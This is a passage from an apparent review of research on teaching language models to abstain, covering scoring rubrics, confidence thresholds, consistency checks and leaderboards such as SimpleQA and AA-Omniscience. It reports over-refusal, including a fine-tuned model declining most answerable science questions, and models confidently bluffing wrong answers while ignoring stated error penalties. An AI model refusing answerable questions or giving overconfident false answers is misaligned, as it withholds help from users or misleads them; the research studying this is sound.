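Che and colleagues tested this approach, giving correctness twice the weight of the Brier score. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that confidence the model states in words would work as well.

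*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to abstain with training a separate copy to judge its answers. It tested Qwen3 14B at confidence thresholds (t) of 0.65 and 0.85. A correct answer scored 1 − t, an error −t and an abstention 0, which is the usual error penalty on a different scale.

The table shows averages over the two thresholds on TriviaQA. The method in the second row leaves the model unchanged, asks it whether its own answer is true, and adjusts the resulting estimate on 500 questions.

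| Method | Share answered | Wrong, as a share of answers | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Original model's confidence, adjusted | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Best of four reinforcement learning designs | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Separate judge of answers | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Twelve reinforcement learning runs across four designs took about 24 hours and gave inconsistent results. For example, the model did better in two of three repetitions when the error penalty matched the threshold in the prompt, but worse in the third. Training the judge three times took less than two hours and improved the score every time.

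Terven and colleagues trained their model briefly, and they don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning. In an earlier round with the same model, the error penalty beat a binary reward by 0.167 points per question. An error penalty can therefore be much better than binary grading but no better than a simple filter.

The judge's gains didn't fully transfer to Natural Questions. It cut the share of wrong answers there from 64% to 43%, but its score was −0.012, slightly worse than abstaining on every question. Strict grading explains some of the shortfall. A human reviewer using ChatGPT's suggestions checked 150 responses and accepted 40 answers that automatic matching had marked wrong. Correcting these labels raised the score to −0.004, still no clear improvement over always abstaining.

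A model can also abstain partway through its reasoning. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to estimate, at each token, the probability that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system stops and abstains. The threshold plays the same role as partial credit for an abstention.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule does at least as well as never quitting. In practice, it saved much of the computing time that long failed attempts waste. Because the language model doesn't change, the rule can't cause the kind of collapse that reinforcement learning can.

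### Refusing questions the model can answer

A model can refuse too often without collapsing. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gao and colleagues' Llama model was right 81.7% of the time before abstention training. After R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know", it was right on 10.3% of questions and abstained on 87.8%. Training with the three-way reward instead did less damage but still raised abstention to 18.1%. When asked what would happen after farmers killed off the local hawks, the three-way model said it didn't know the exact outcome, while the KARL model correctly chose a rise in mice and rats.

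The papers measure this failure differently. Gao and colleagues use Rely and the change in accuracy. Che and colleagues make the model answer questions it has refused, which directly shows whether it knew the answers. Terven and colleagues report the share of questions answered and the share of those answers that are wrong, and compare the model's score with the 0 it would get by always abstaining.

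Pan and colleagues combine AbstentionBench's precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, with recall in an F-score. That F-score can be high even for a model that refuses everything. If half of the questions have no answer, such a model has perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F-score of 67%, so the separate accuracy figure is essential. Damani and colleagues' models answer every question, so over-refusal can arise only later, when someone sets a threshold.

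Davidov and colleagues report accuracy on the attempts that the system finishes, which can hide how many correct answers it loses. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Microsoft's small Phi-3 model normally gets 16% right. When the system abandons 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers are right, compared with 34% for the best rival method. But 64% of one tenth is 6.4% of all the problems, so the system has also lost about three in five of the correct answers Phi-3 would have given.

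## Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

A developer who trains a model to abstain has to set a penalty for wrong answers, and one who filters finished answers has to pick a threshold. A benchmark can instead state the scoring rule in the question, so that the model is given the penalty before it answers or abstains. In *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai and his co-authors proposed adding such rules to existing benchmarks and called the stated thresholds explicit confidence targets.

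### From confidence targets to open rubrics

They suggested telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For t = 0, where a wrong answer loses no points, they suggested the wording "Make your best guess even if you are unsure".

The preprint lists penalties of 1 for t = 0.5, 2 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. The second is a mistake, because t/(1 − t) is 3 when t is 0.75. A prompt that copied it would contain conflicting instructions. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% sure gains 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points on average by answering, but the 0.75 threshold requires it to abstain.

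In the 2026 *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can tell how the grader will treat errors and abstentions, and "closed rubric" if not. They word the rule in two ways. For t = 0.75, the two versions amount to this:

- A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0, so answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right.
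- A correct answer earns full credit, "I don't know" earns 75% credit and a wrong answer earns nothing, so answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right.

Both versions set the same threshold. In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues used the version that gives credit for abstaining, and a small side test suggested that models do about as well with the other.

Error penalties are old, but graders of language models have usually applied them without telling the model beforehand, so it can't take them into account when deciding whether to answer. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, and a wrong answer loses L points. If L = 1, it should answer, for an average gain of 0.2 points. If L = 3, it should abstain, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average. If the question doesn't state L, either choice is a mistake under one of the two penalties. The preprint concludes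 that one model can be best at every penalty if the question states it, but otherwise only if the model is always right.

Stating the penalty in the question also partly answers the complaint that any penalty is arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users, and Kalai and his co-authors consider it impractical to measure. They doubt that developers would agree on a hidden value, much as students would object to a secret deduction for mistakes. If the question states the rule, they argue, even a randomly chosen threshold allows objective grading.

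"Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls the desired behaviour "behavioural calibration". The model gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident, where t is the threshold stated in the prompt, and doesn't have to report a percentage. A tester compares its accuracy and error rate at several thresholds. A model calibrated in this sense should be right on between half and three quarters of the questions it answers at t = 0.5 but declines at t = 0.75.

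Kalai and his co-authors also want the rule added to popular benchmarks. Most earlier work put error penalties into specialized hallucination tests, which left the popular benchmarks unchanged. On SWE-bench, for example, a coding model would submit a patch only if it was more than t confident that the patch was correct. Benchmark owners might not agree to this.

### Four frontier models and a consistency check

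The *Nature* paper tests whether an open rubric would give developers a reason to adopt a known remedy for hallucination, the consistency check. A model answers the same question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer, and if they don't, it returns "I don't know". In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each on its default settings.

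Each cell in the table shows the model's average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
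| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 points, but its error rate (its accuracy minus its L = 1 score) fell from 28% to 9%. The check removed about two thirds of Gemini's errors, yet a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including L = 0.

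Kalai and colleagues changed the check at L = 0, where the instruction is never to abstain. The model can't answer "I don't know" there, so it picks the better of its two answers instead. That choice should raise accuracy a little if the model judges better than chance, and the gains at L = 0 were 1 or 2 points. The result therefore shows that a system which can read the rule can guess when guessing scores and withhold answers when errors lose points. It doesn't show that stating a rule stops withheld answers from lowering accuracy.

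The table also shows that all four models score higher with the check at L = 1 under the closed rubric, where the penalty is unstated. By the published scores, the check raises the net score once L is above about 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, and at lower values for the others. Horokh and Rizzo report in their lecture notes that under closed rubrics the model with the check loses on net score, but in the paper's figures that holds only when errors carry no penalty. With the open rubric, a developer no longer has to choose between doing well on accuracy and doing well on a test with penalties.

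Stating the rule helped even without the check. At L = 1 it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, though Gemini 3 Pro gained only 0.03. The check alone helped Gemini and GPT-5 more than the rule alone did, and helped the other two models about as much. Using both gave the best scores.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the rule increased abstention. With no rule, Grok 4 left about 4% of questions unanswered. Under the L = 1 rule it scored 0.22, which is its accuracy minus its error rate. If its accuracy was no higher than the 49% it reached when told to guess, it was wrong on at most 27% of questions and left at least 24% unanswered. By the same calculation, GPT-5's abstention rate rose from about 7% to at least 18%. The models kept abstaining more as the stated threshold rose towards 0.9, with one exception.

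Without the check, all four models still abstained too little and scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, worse than a model that always abstains. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it could abstain whenever it was less than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models may also have ignored the rule, which could produce the same score.

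The paper names GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, a copy of the notes that accompany the code, lists GPT-5.2 with the same total bill of $2,778.56, so it is unclear which model was run. The notes also show that open rubrics are less practical than closed ones, because testers must collect new answers for each penalty. Under a closed rubric, they can collect one set of answers and rescore it at any penalty. In this experiment, every model therefore answered each question ten times, which came to 43,260 answers per model before the consistency checks.

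### How GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues ran the same test on the two small OpenAI models whose SimpleQA scores had been their best example of a leaderboard ranking the wrong model higher. They used the open rubric for L = 0, which states that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Rubric | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
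| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Open, L = 0 | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Open, L = 0 | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini leads GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points of accuracy when no scoring rule is stated, but GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6 points when the rule is stated. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.01). Stating the rule barely changed o4-mini, which was already guessing at nearly everything.

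When guessing, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right, so only around 9% of the additional attempts succeeded. With no instructions on how to behave, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered, which shows that it tended to skip questions it was more likely to get wrong. Over the whole test, the extra guesses added about 250 correct answers and 2,400 wrong ones.

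A leaderboard that uses this rubric would therefore no longer rank GPT-5-mini lower for its caution, and the model could stay cautious in conversations where nobody asks it to guess. The rubric doesn't reward that caution, however, because at L = 0 the model that guesses best still ranks first.

### Whether abstention follows the stated number

The people who proposed the method also ran the *Nature* experiment, and other tests are less encouraging. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) introduced RiskEval, which gives a model a stated penalty for errors and compares its decision to answer or abstain with the best decision given its own reported confidence. Abstention stayed low as the penalty rose. Because the models kept making mistakes, their average scores became strongly negative at high penalties.

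On two sets of expert-level questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, the agreement between the models' decisions and their reported confidence fell sharply at high penalties. Higher penalties had little effect on the models' accuracy or reported confidence. The models kept answering even when their reported confidence was too low to justify it. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 10, a model that reports 60% confidence can expect to lose 3.4 points by answering. The researchers also explicitly told the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, but this had a negligible effect on their behaviour.

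*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, describing frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty is stated only in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports a milder result from 2025, in which Wu and co-authors (not the group that trained models with a confidence reward) stated rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but they still did not always make the choices that would have earned the most points.

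These results don't support a single estimate of how much abstention changes with t. Grok 4's abstention rate changed by at least 20 points between no rule and L = 1, but abstention hardly changed in RiskEval. The tests used different models, questions and penalties, and their wording may also have affected the results. RiskEval stated a penalty for errors, while the main *Nature* experiment offered credit for abstaining. The same review reports that I-CALM, a 2026 study by Zong and colleagues, found models far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

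Part of that difference may be plain arithmetic. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention a points and an error −L, answering is worthwhile when

p > (a + L)/(1 + L).

When a = 0 and L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. Raising the credit for abstaining by half a point moves it to 0.875, while raising the penalty by half a point moves it only to about 0.78. A perfect test-taker would therefore also react more to the abstention reward, point for point. To tell whether models have an additional preference for one wording, a test has to compare rules that set the same threshold. The small side test in *Nature* did this and found little difference.

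A scoring rule also tells the model that it may abstain, so a model might say "I don't know" more often simply because the prompt mentions the phrase, regardless of the stated number. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* examines whether, for open models and answerable questions, the stated threshold still affects decisions once the prompt has mentioned abstention. In the *Nature* experiment, the instructions for L = 1, 3 and 9 all mention abstaining, so a rise in abstention from one to the next can't come from the mention alone. Comparing a closed rubric with any one of them can't separate the effect of the mention from the effect of the number.

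Training a model to follow a stated number is also hard. Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model ignored the threshold in its prompt, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites that failure as a sign of how hard it is to make one model follow whatever target a user names. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models that were each trained for a single penalty outperformed one model trained to adjust to whatever penalty it was given.

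### Users who state no threshold

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and say that closed rubrics are therefore closer to real use. In defence of stating the rule, they argue that people also guess more in exams than in ordinary life, and that this does no harm because they know when they are taking an exam. A stated rule gives a language model the same information, so a benchmark could ask for guesses without encouraging them elsewhere.

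That works only if the model is cautious when no rule is stated, which an open-rubric test doesn't measure. A model could follow every stated threshold, bluff whenever the prompt gives none, and still top the leaderboard. The proposal removes the penalty for a cautious default, but confirming that a model has one would require another check, such as a closed test that counts errors.

The preprint allows the rule to go in the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A company offering medical information could therefore set t = 0.9 for every question, even if its users never state a threshold. This would only work if the model followed the instruction, and RiskEval found that models didn't reliably do so when penalties were high.

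Horokh and Rizzo's notes on Kalai's lecture raise a harder case, in which the right threshold depends on circumstances that the question doesn't mention. A wrong birthday is harmless in idle conversation, but it could be harmful in a hospital that needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. The notes propose changing the rubrics of standard tests such as AIME and GPQA so that models learn to say "I don't know". This would teach models to abstain, but not how to judge when a mistake is serious. The *Nature* paper suggests that closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each context could measure that judgement, but notes that assessing different harms is difficult. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

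### Obedience and self-knowledge

A model can score low under an open rubric because it ignores the penalty or because it is overconfident. Suppose the stated penalty is 3 points per wrong answer, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of 100 questions and a 10% chance on the other 60. If it answers only the 40, it gets 36 right and 4 wrong, for 24 points. If it knows its chances but ignores the rule and answers everything, it gets 42 right and 58 wrong, for −132 points. If it follows the rule but is 90% sure of every answer, it also answers everything and scores −132.

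The model that answers despite low confidence and the model that overestimates its accuracy get the same score but need different remedies. Software that withholds answers below 75% confidence would raise the first model's score to 24 points and leave the second's unchanged. In RiskEval, applying the threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards improved their scores, so at least part of the failure came from not acting on the confidence they reported. The 2025 multiple-choice study supports this, since its models chose better when deciding whether to answer or refuse was a separate task, or when the researchers split the work into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

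An open-rubric score therefore measures instruction-following along with honesty. Kalai and colleagues want this, because they regard control over abstention as part of reliability. They compare the ideal model to a good student, who is "both knowledgeable and attuned to when guessing is appropriate". That is a fair position for a company that wants to set a threshold and rely on it. The score is less satisfactory as a measure of hallucination, because a model that would rarely have bluffed without the instruction might still lose points for failing to adjust to L = 9.

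Prompt wording can't help a model that doesn't know when it is likely to be wrong, and models have done poorly in recent tests of their stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and scored their confidence with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time but always claims certainty has an average Brier score of 0.30, worse than the roughly 0.19 for someone who picks blindly among four options and states 25% confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. More reasoning effort generally helped, and two models beat the human tester.

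*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six laboratories that answer questions by working through evidence, found the same overconfidence in newer systems. The models routinely reported 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers in that range, so a confidence threshold of 0.75 would let nearly all of them through. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more, so a threshold could filter out some of its answers. None of the models abstained, but the audit gave no points for abstaining.

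Kalai and colleagues treat this weakness as a reason for open rubrics. A model that is told the penalty and still scores below zero is either overconfident or doesn't adjust, and plain accuracy would hide that. Their consistency check, which compares two answers, raised every model's score at every stated penalty. This suggests that the models have usable information they don't act on unprompted. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites supporting evidence that a model's internal states carry information about its errors beyond what it reports, and that in one model confidence causally drives the decision to abstain. A stated rule gives a developer a reason to use that information, but this can only help on questions where the information exists.

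Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that right, wrong and abstaining are crude categories. A person who is 60% sure and faces a threshold of 75% can stay silent, but they can also say "I would guess", leave out the doubtful detail or ask what the answer is for. An open rubric that gives 75% credit for "I don't know" has no score for these other responses, and under SimpleQA's grading a hedged wrong answer counts as wrong.

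## How readily each developer's models say "I don't know"

In their February 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues also tested the four frontier models on SimpleQA without stating a scoring rule, which shows how readily each abstains by default. They accessed all four through OpenRouter and used the same model to grade every answer.

### Four models on SimpleQA

The published scores don't include abstention rates, but the rates can be calculated from them. Grok 4's accuracy was 0.49 and its score at L = 1 was 0.02, so it answered 47% of the questions wrong and left the remaining 4% unanswered. Every figure in the table except accuracy is calculated this way. Because the published scores are given to two decimal places, the abstention rates could be off by about a percentage point.

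| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions, and none of the other three models declined more than about 7%. Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever abstained, yet it made slightly fewer errors than Claude because it answered far more questions correctly. Gemini had the highest accuracy, the lowest error rate and the smallest share of wrong answers among its attempts. But when it didn't give the right answer, it was the most likely of the four to give a wrong one rather than abstain (last column).

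Claude's caution puts it ahead of Grok 4 when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.7 points, and ahead of GPT-5 when it exceeds about 0.86. Gemini outscores Claude at any penalty because it had more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Claude's accuracy was low partly because it declined to answer some questions. When the prompt stated that only correct answers would count, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while the other models' accuracy rose by at most one percentage point. Assuming Claude then attempted every question, it was right on about 27% of those it had previously declined, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer. It had been declining the questions it was less likely to get right, as a good abstention policy should.

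The consistency check from the same experiment gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty each model had but didn't report. It withholds an answer when the model judges that its two attempts disagree. These figures are again calculated from the scores without a stated rule.

| Model | No answer, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% → 30% | 28% → 9% |
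| GPT-5 | 7% → 44% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 4% → 49% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% → 46% | 30% → 20% |

With the check, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude all left between 44% and 49% of the questions unanswered. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had evidently been giving answers they couldn't reproduce on around two questions in five, while admitting doubt on very few. The three models differed much less in how unsure they were than in how often they said so. Claude still made the most errors of the four models, which means it gave the same wrong answer both times more often than the others did. Each model judged its own pair of answers, and some may have judged more strictly, which weakens the comparison.

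Kalai and colleagues warn that this was "not a controlled evaluation across models". They didn't tune the models or equalize the cost of running them, and the OpenAI row may show results for GPT-5.2, the model listed in their code notes.

Claude's higher abstention rate doesn't mean that Anthropic's models reliably admit ignorance. In November 2025 the researchers asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB means. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that it was most commonly a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". ChatGPT and DeepSeek also invented expansions.

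### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

SimpleQA's questions date from 2024. For newer models, the most frequently updated comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test with 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The test covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. In October 2026 the company dropped questions that too many models could answer and released version 1.1. That version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and models answer them without tools such as web search.

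Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model:

- accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly;
- a net score from −100 to 100, which is accuracy minus the share of all questions answered wrongly, and so the score at L = 1 in points per 100 questions;
- a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, that is, by wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions together.

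The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, which include those it declines to answer. It is not the share of all questions that the model gets wrong. Artificial Analysis reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57%, so it could have been wrong on at most 43% of the questions. At that accuracy, a hallucination rate of 86% would mean wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (0.86 × 43).

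On this measure, a model that attempts every question and never gives a partial answer has a rate of 100%, even if it is right 95% of the time, and a model that declines everything has a rate of 0%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, its rate is 20%, because it got 10 wrong out of the 50 it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but out of 30, and its rate rises to 33%.

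The rate is useful because it separates the willingness to guess from knowledge better than the plain error rate does. It asks how a model behaves on the questions it can't answer, and two models with very different amounts of knowledge can have the same rate. For someone who wants to know how often a model will mislead them, the share of all questions answered wrongly is the better figure, and it follows from the published ones. With accuracy a and hallucination rate h, both as fractions, that share is

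h × (1 − a),

and the net score divided by 100 is a − h(1 − a). Any two of the three published figures give the third.

Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With these weights, a model should expect guessing to raise its index score only when its confidence is above a fairly high threshold, which varies by model. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, whose results are below, the threshold is about 58%, slightly higher than the net score's 50%.

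Developers might train on a test's published questions, so Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private to check for this. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private sets correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.991), and public scores were 0.2 points lower on average, so there's no sign of much training on the public questions.

### The leaders in late 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes the top three models on each measure. By early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Cohere's Command A+ at 14%.

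The next table uses the formula above to calculate the missing figures. Where Artificial Analysis gives only one figure for a model, the model's absence from the other top-three lists limits what its other figures can be. For example, Argon's net score can't be higher than Fable's 46.

| Model and effort setting | Net score | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Partial or no answer |
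|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 54 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | at most 46 | at most 48% | 4% | at most 4% | at least 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 48 | at most 66% | at most 53% | at most 18% | at least 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 46 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | about 10% |

Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers and about 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 35%, and Carbon scores higher if the penalty is above that. Argon, whose 4% looks like the most impressive result in the table, left at least half of the questions without a full answer.

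The table shows the reverse of the February result on SimpleQA, where Google's model almost never declined to answer and Anthropic's declined a third of the questions. The tests and effort settings differ, but the leading developer has also changed between Artificial Analysis's own earlier rankings.

| Date | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | Claude models (Anthropic) |
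| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), 57% | Grok 4.20 (xAI), 17% |
| November 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 4% |

At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's overall lead to its low hallucination rates, and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Within a year, Anthropic led on accuracy instead. In five months, xAI went from having the highest accuracy to having the lowest hallucination rate. These changes don't fit the idea that each company has a settled attitude towards guessing.

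Net scores also improved greatly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points when it joined the ranking shortly after the launch, and only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero. The other 36 were wrong at least as often as they were right. Gemini 3 Pro led mostly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. A year later the top score was 54, even though the harder version 1.1 lowered most models' scores.

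No OpenAI or xAI model appears in any of the three lists for November. Any OpenAI model in the ranking therefore had a net score of 46 or less, an accuracy of 66% or less and a hallucination rate of 14% or more. Its performance could still have been anywhere from good to poor. The ranking also dates quickly, since by 20 November Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

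Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also differ from one another. DeepSeek's model made up an expansion for PGGB and, in the blogger's test described earlier, gave a wrong birthday for Kalai three times in a row. But in April 2026, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had the third-lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 25%.

### Longer answers and everyday questions

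Both tests ask for a single fact. On SimpleQA, Claude was wrong on 30% of the questions and OpenAI's model on 44%. The ranking reverses on HalluHard, which checks every claim in a longer answer against the source that the model cites. On its legal questions, 44.8% of the claims by Claude Opus 4.5 failed the check, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.2 at high effort. If the code notes correctly identify the model that Kalai and colleagues ran, both comparisons involve the same two models.

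HalluHard leaves abstentions out of its hallucination rate, so a model gets no direct benefit from declining a question. A model can lower its rate only by being right more often or by leaving out claims it can't support. Declining a question about an obscure award may be a different skill from omitting a doubtful detail from a page of legal analysis, and a company could easily train one without the other.

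For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the responses to 22 questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five marking criteria included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty and whether it gave the same answer over time.

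The chatbots answered many of these questions accurately, and on the more sensitive ones none repeated the misinformation Full Fact was watching for. Their typical faults were ones SimpleQA isn't designed to detect. They presented outdated figures or policies as current, and some gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout. One model, in Full Fact's words, "abandoned a coherent answer altogether".

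For most of these faults, "I don't know" would have been the wrong response. A user who asks about voter ID needs to know the rule and where it applies. A chatbot could include or omit where the rule applies regardless of its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The 22 questions are too few to separate developers whose chatbots perform similarly, but they are much closer to what people ask than a question about a 2010 engineering award.

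### What the developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, ranks abstaining above a wrong answer and below a correct one. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, call this ranking vague. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer satisfies it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer whenever it is more than 1% sure under a penalty of 0.01 points, but only when it is more than 99% sure under a penalty of 99 points. GPT-5 abstained on 7% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-mini on 63%, and both rates are compatible with the Model Spec.

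Anthropic's position is more definite, because the net score that Kalai and colleagues cite from its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 sets the penalty at L = 1. Anthropic might still use a different penalty in training, since developers can reward models differently from how they evaluate them. The net score doesn't favour Anthropic's own models. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro scored 43 points per 100 questions on it, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7. Google also leads on AA-Omniscience, which uses the same penalty.

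The clearest evidence about Google is in its advertising. Kalai and colleagues cite its announcement of Gemini 3, which used plain accuracy as the headline result on SimpleQA, something the test's designers did not intend. That measure favored Gemini 3 Pro, which was the most accurate of the four models and almost never abstained. But the model also had much more factual knowledge than its rivals, and companies usually advertise whichever figure makes their model look best, so the announcement doesn't show that Google rewarded guessing in training.

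### Why the gaps don't reveal the grading

Under a binary reward, abstention in Gao and colleagues' open models fell from 32.5% to zero. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and the other three models on SimpleQA is about as large, so grading is a plausible cause. But the companies' models differ in several other ways that could produce the same gap, and outside researchers can't control for those differences.

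Models abstain at different rates partly because some know more than others. If two models have the same confidence threshold for answering, the one that knows more will be above it more often. Gemini 3 Pro didn't answer 29% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so even if it had known exactly which ones it would miss, it would have declined no more than that. For Claude the figure is 63%. Knowledge depends partly on size, and Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4's early lead in accuracy might reflect its 3 trillion parameters, a number Elon Musk had disclosed. But differences in knowledge can't explain why Gemini abstained on only 1% of the questions when it got 28% wrong.

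The differences within one company are as large as those between companies. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of SimpleQA questions unanswered, compared with about 7% for GPT-5 and 2.6% for o4-mini under the same test procedure. GPT-5-mini knows less than GPT-5, which explains part of the gap between them. Knowledge can't explain much of the gap with o4-mini, which knows about as much, so OpenAI must have changed something else between those two models. This could have been the reward, the examples the model imitated first, or the preference training.

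The experiments with open models give reasons to take the last two seriously. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, preference training raised abstention recall by ten points, and the verifiable-reward stage that followed lowered it by two. A company whose models abstain often might use the same binary reward as its competitors but reward abstention more than they do in preference training.

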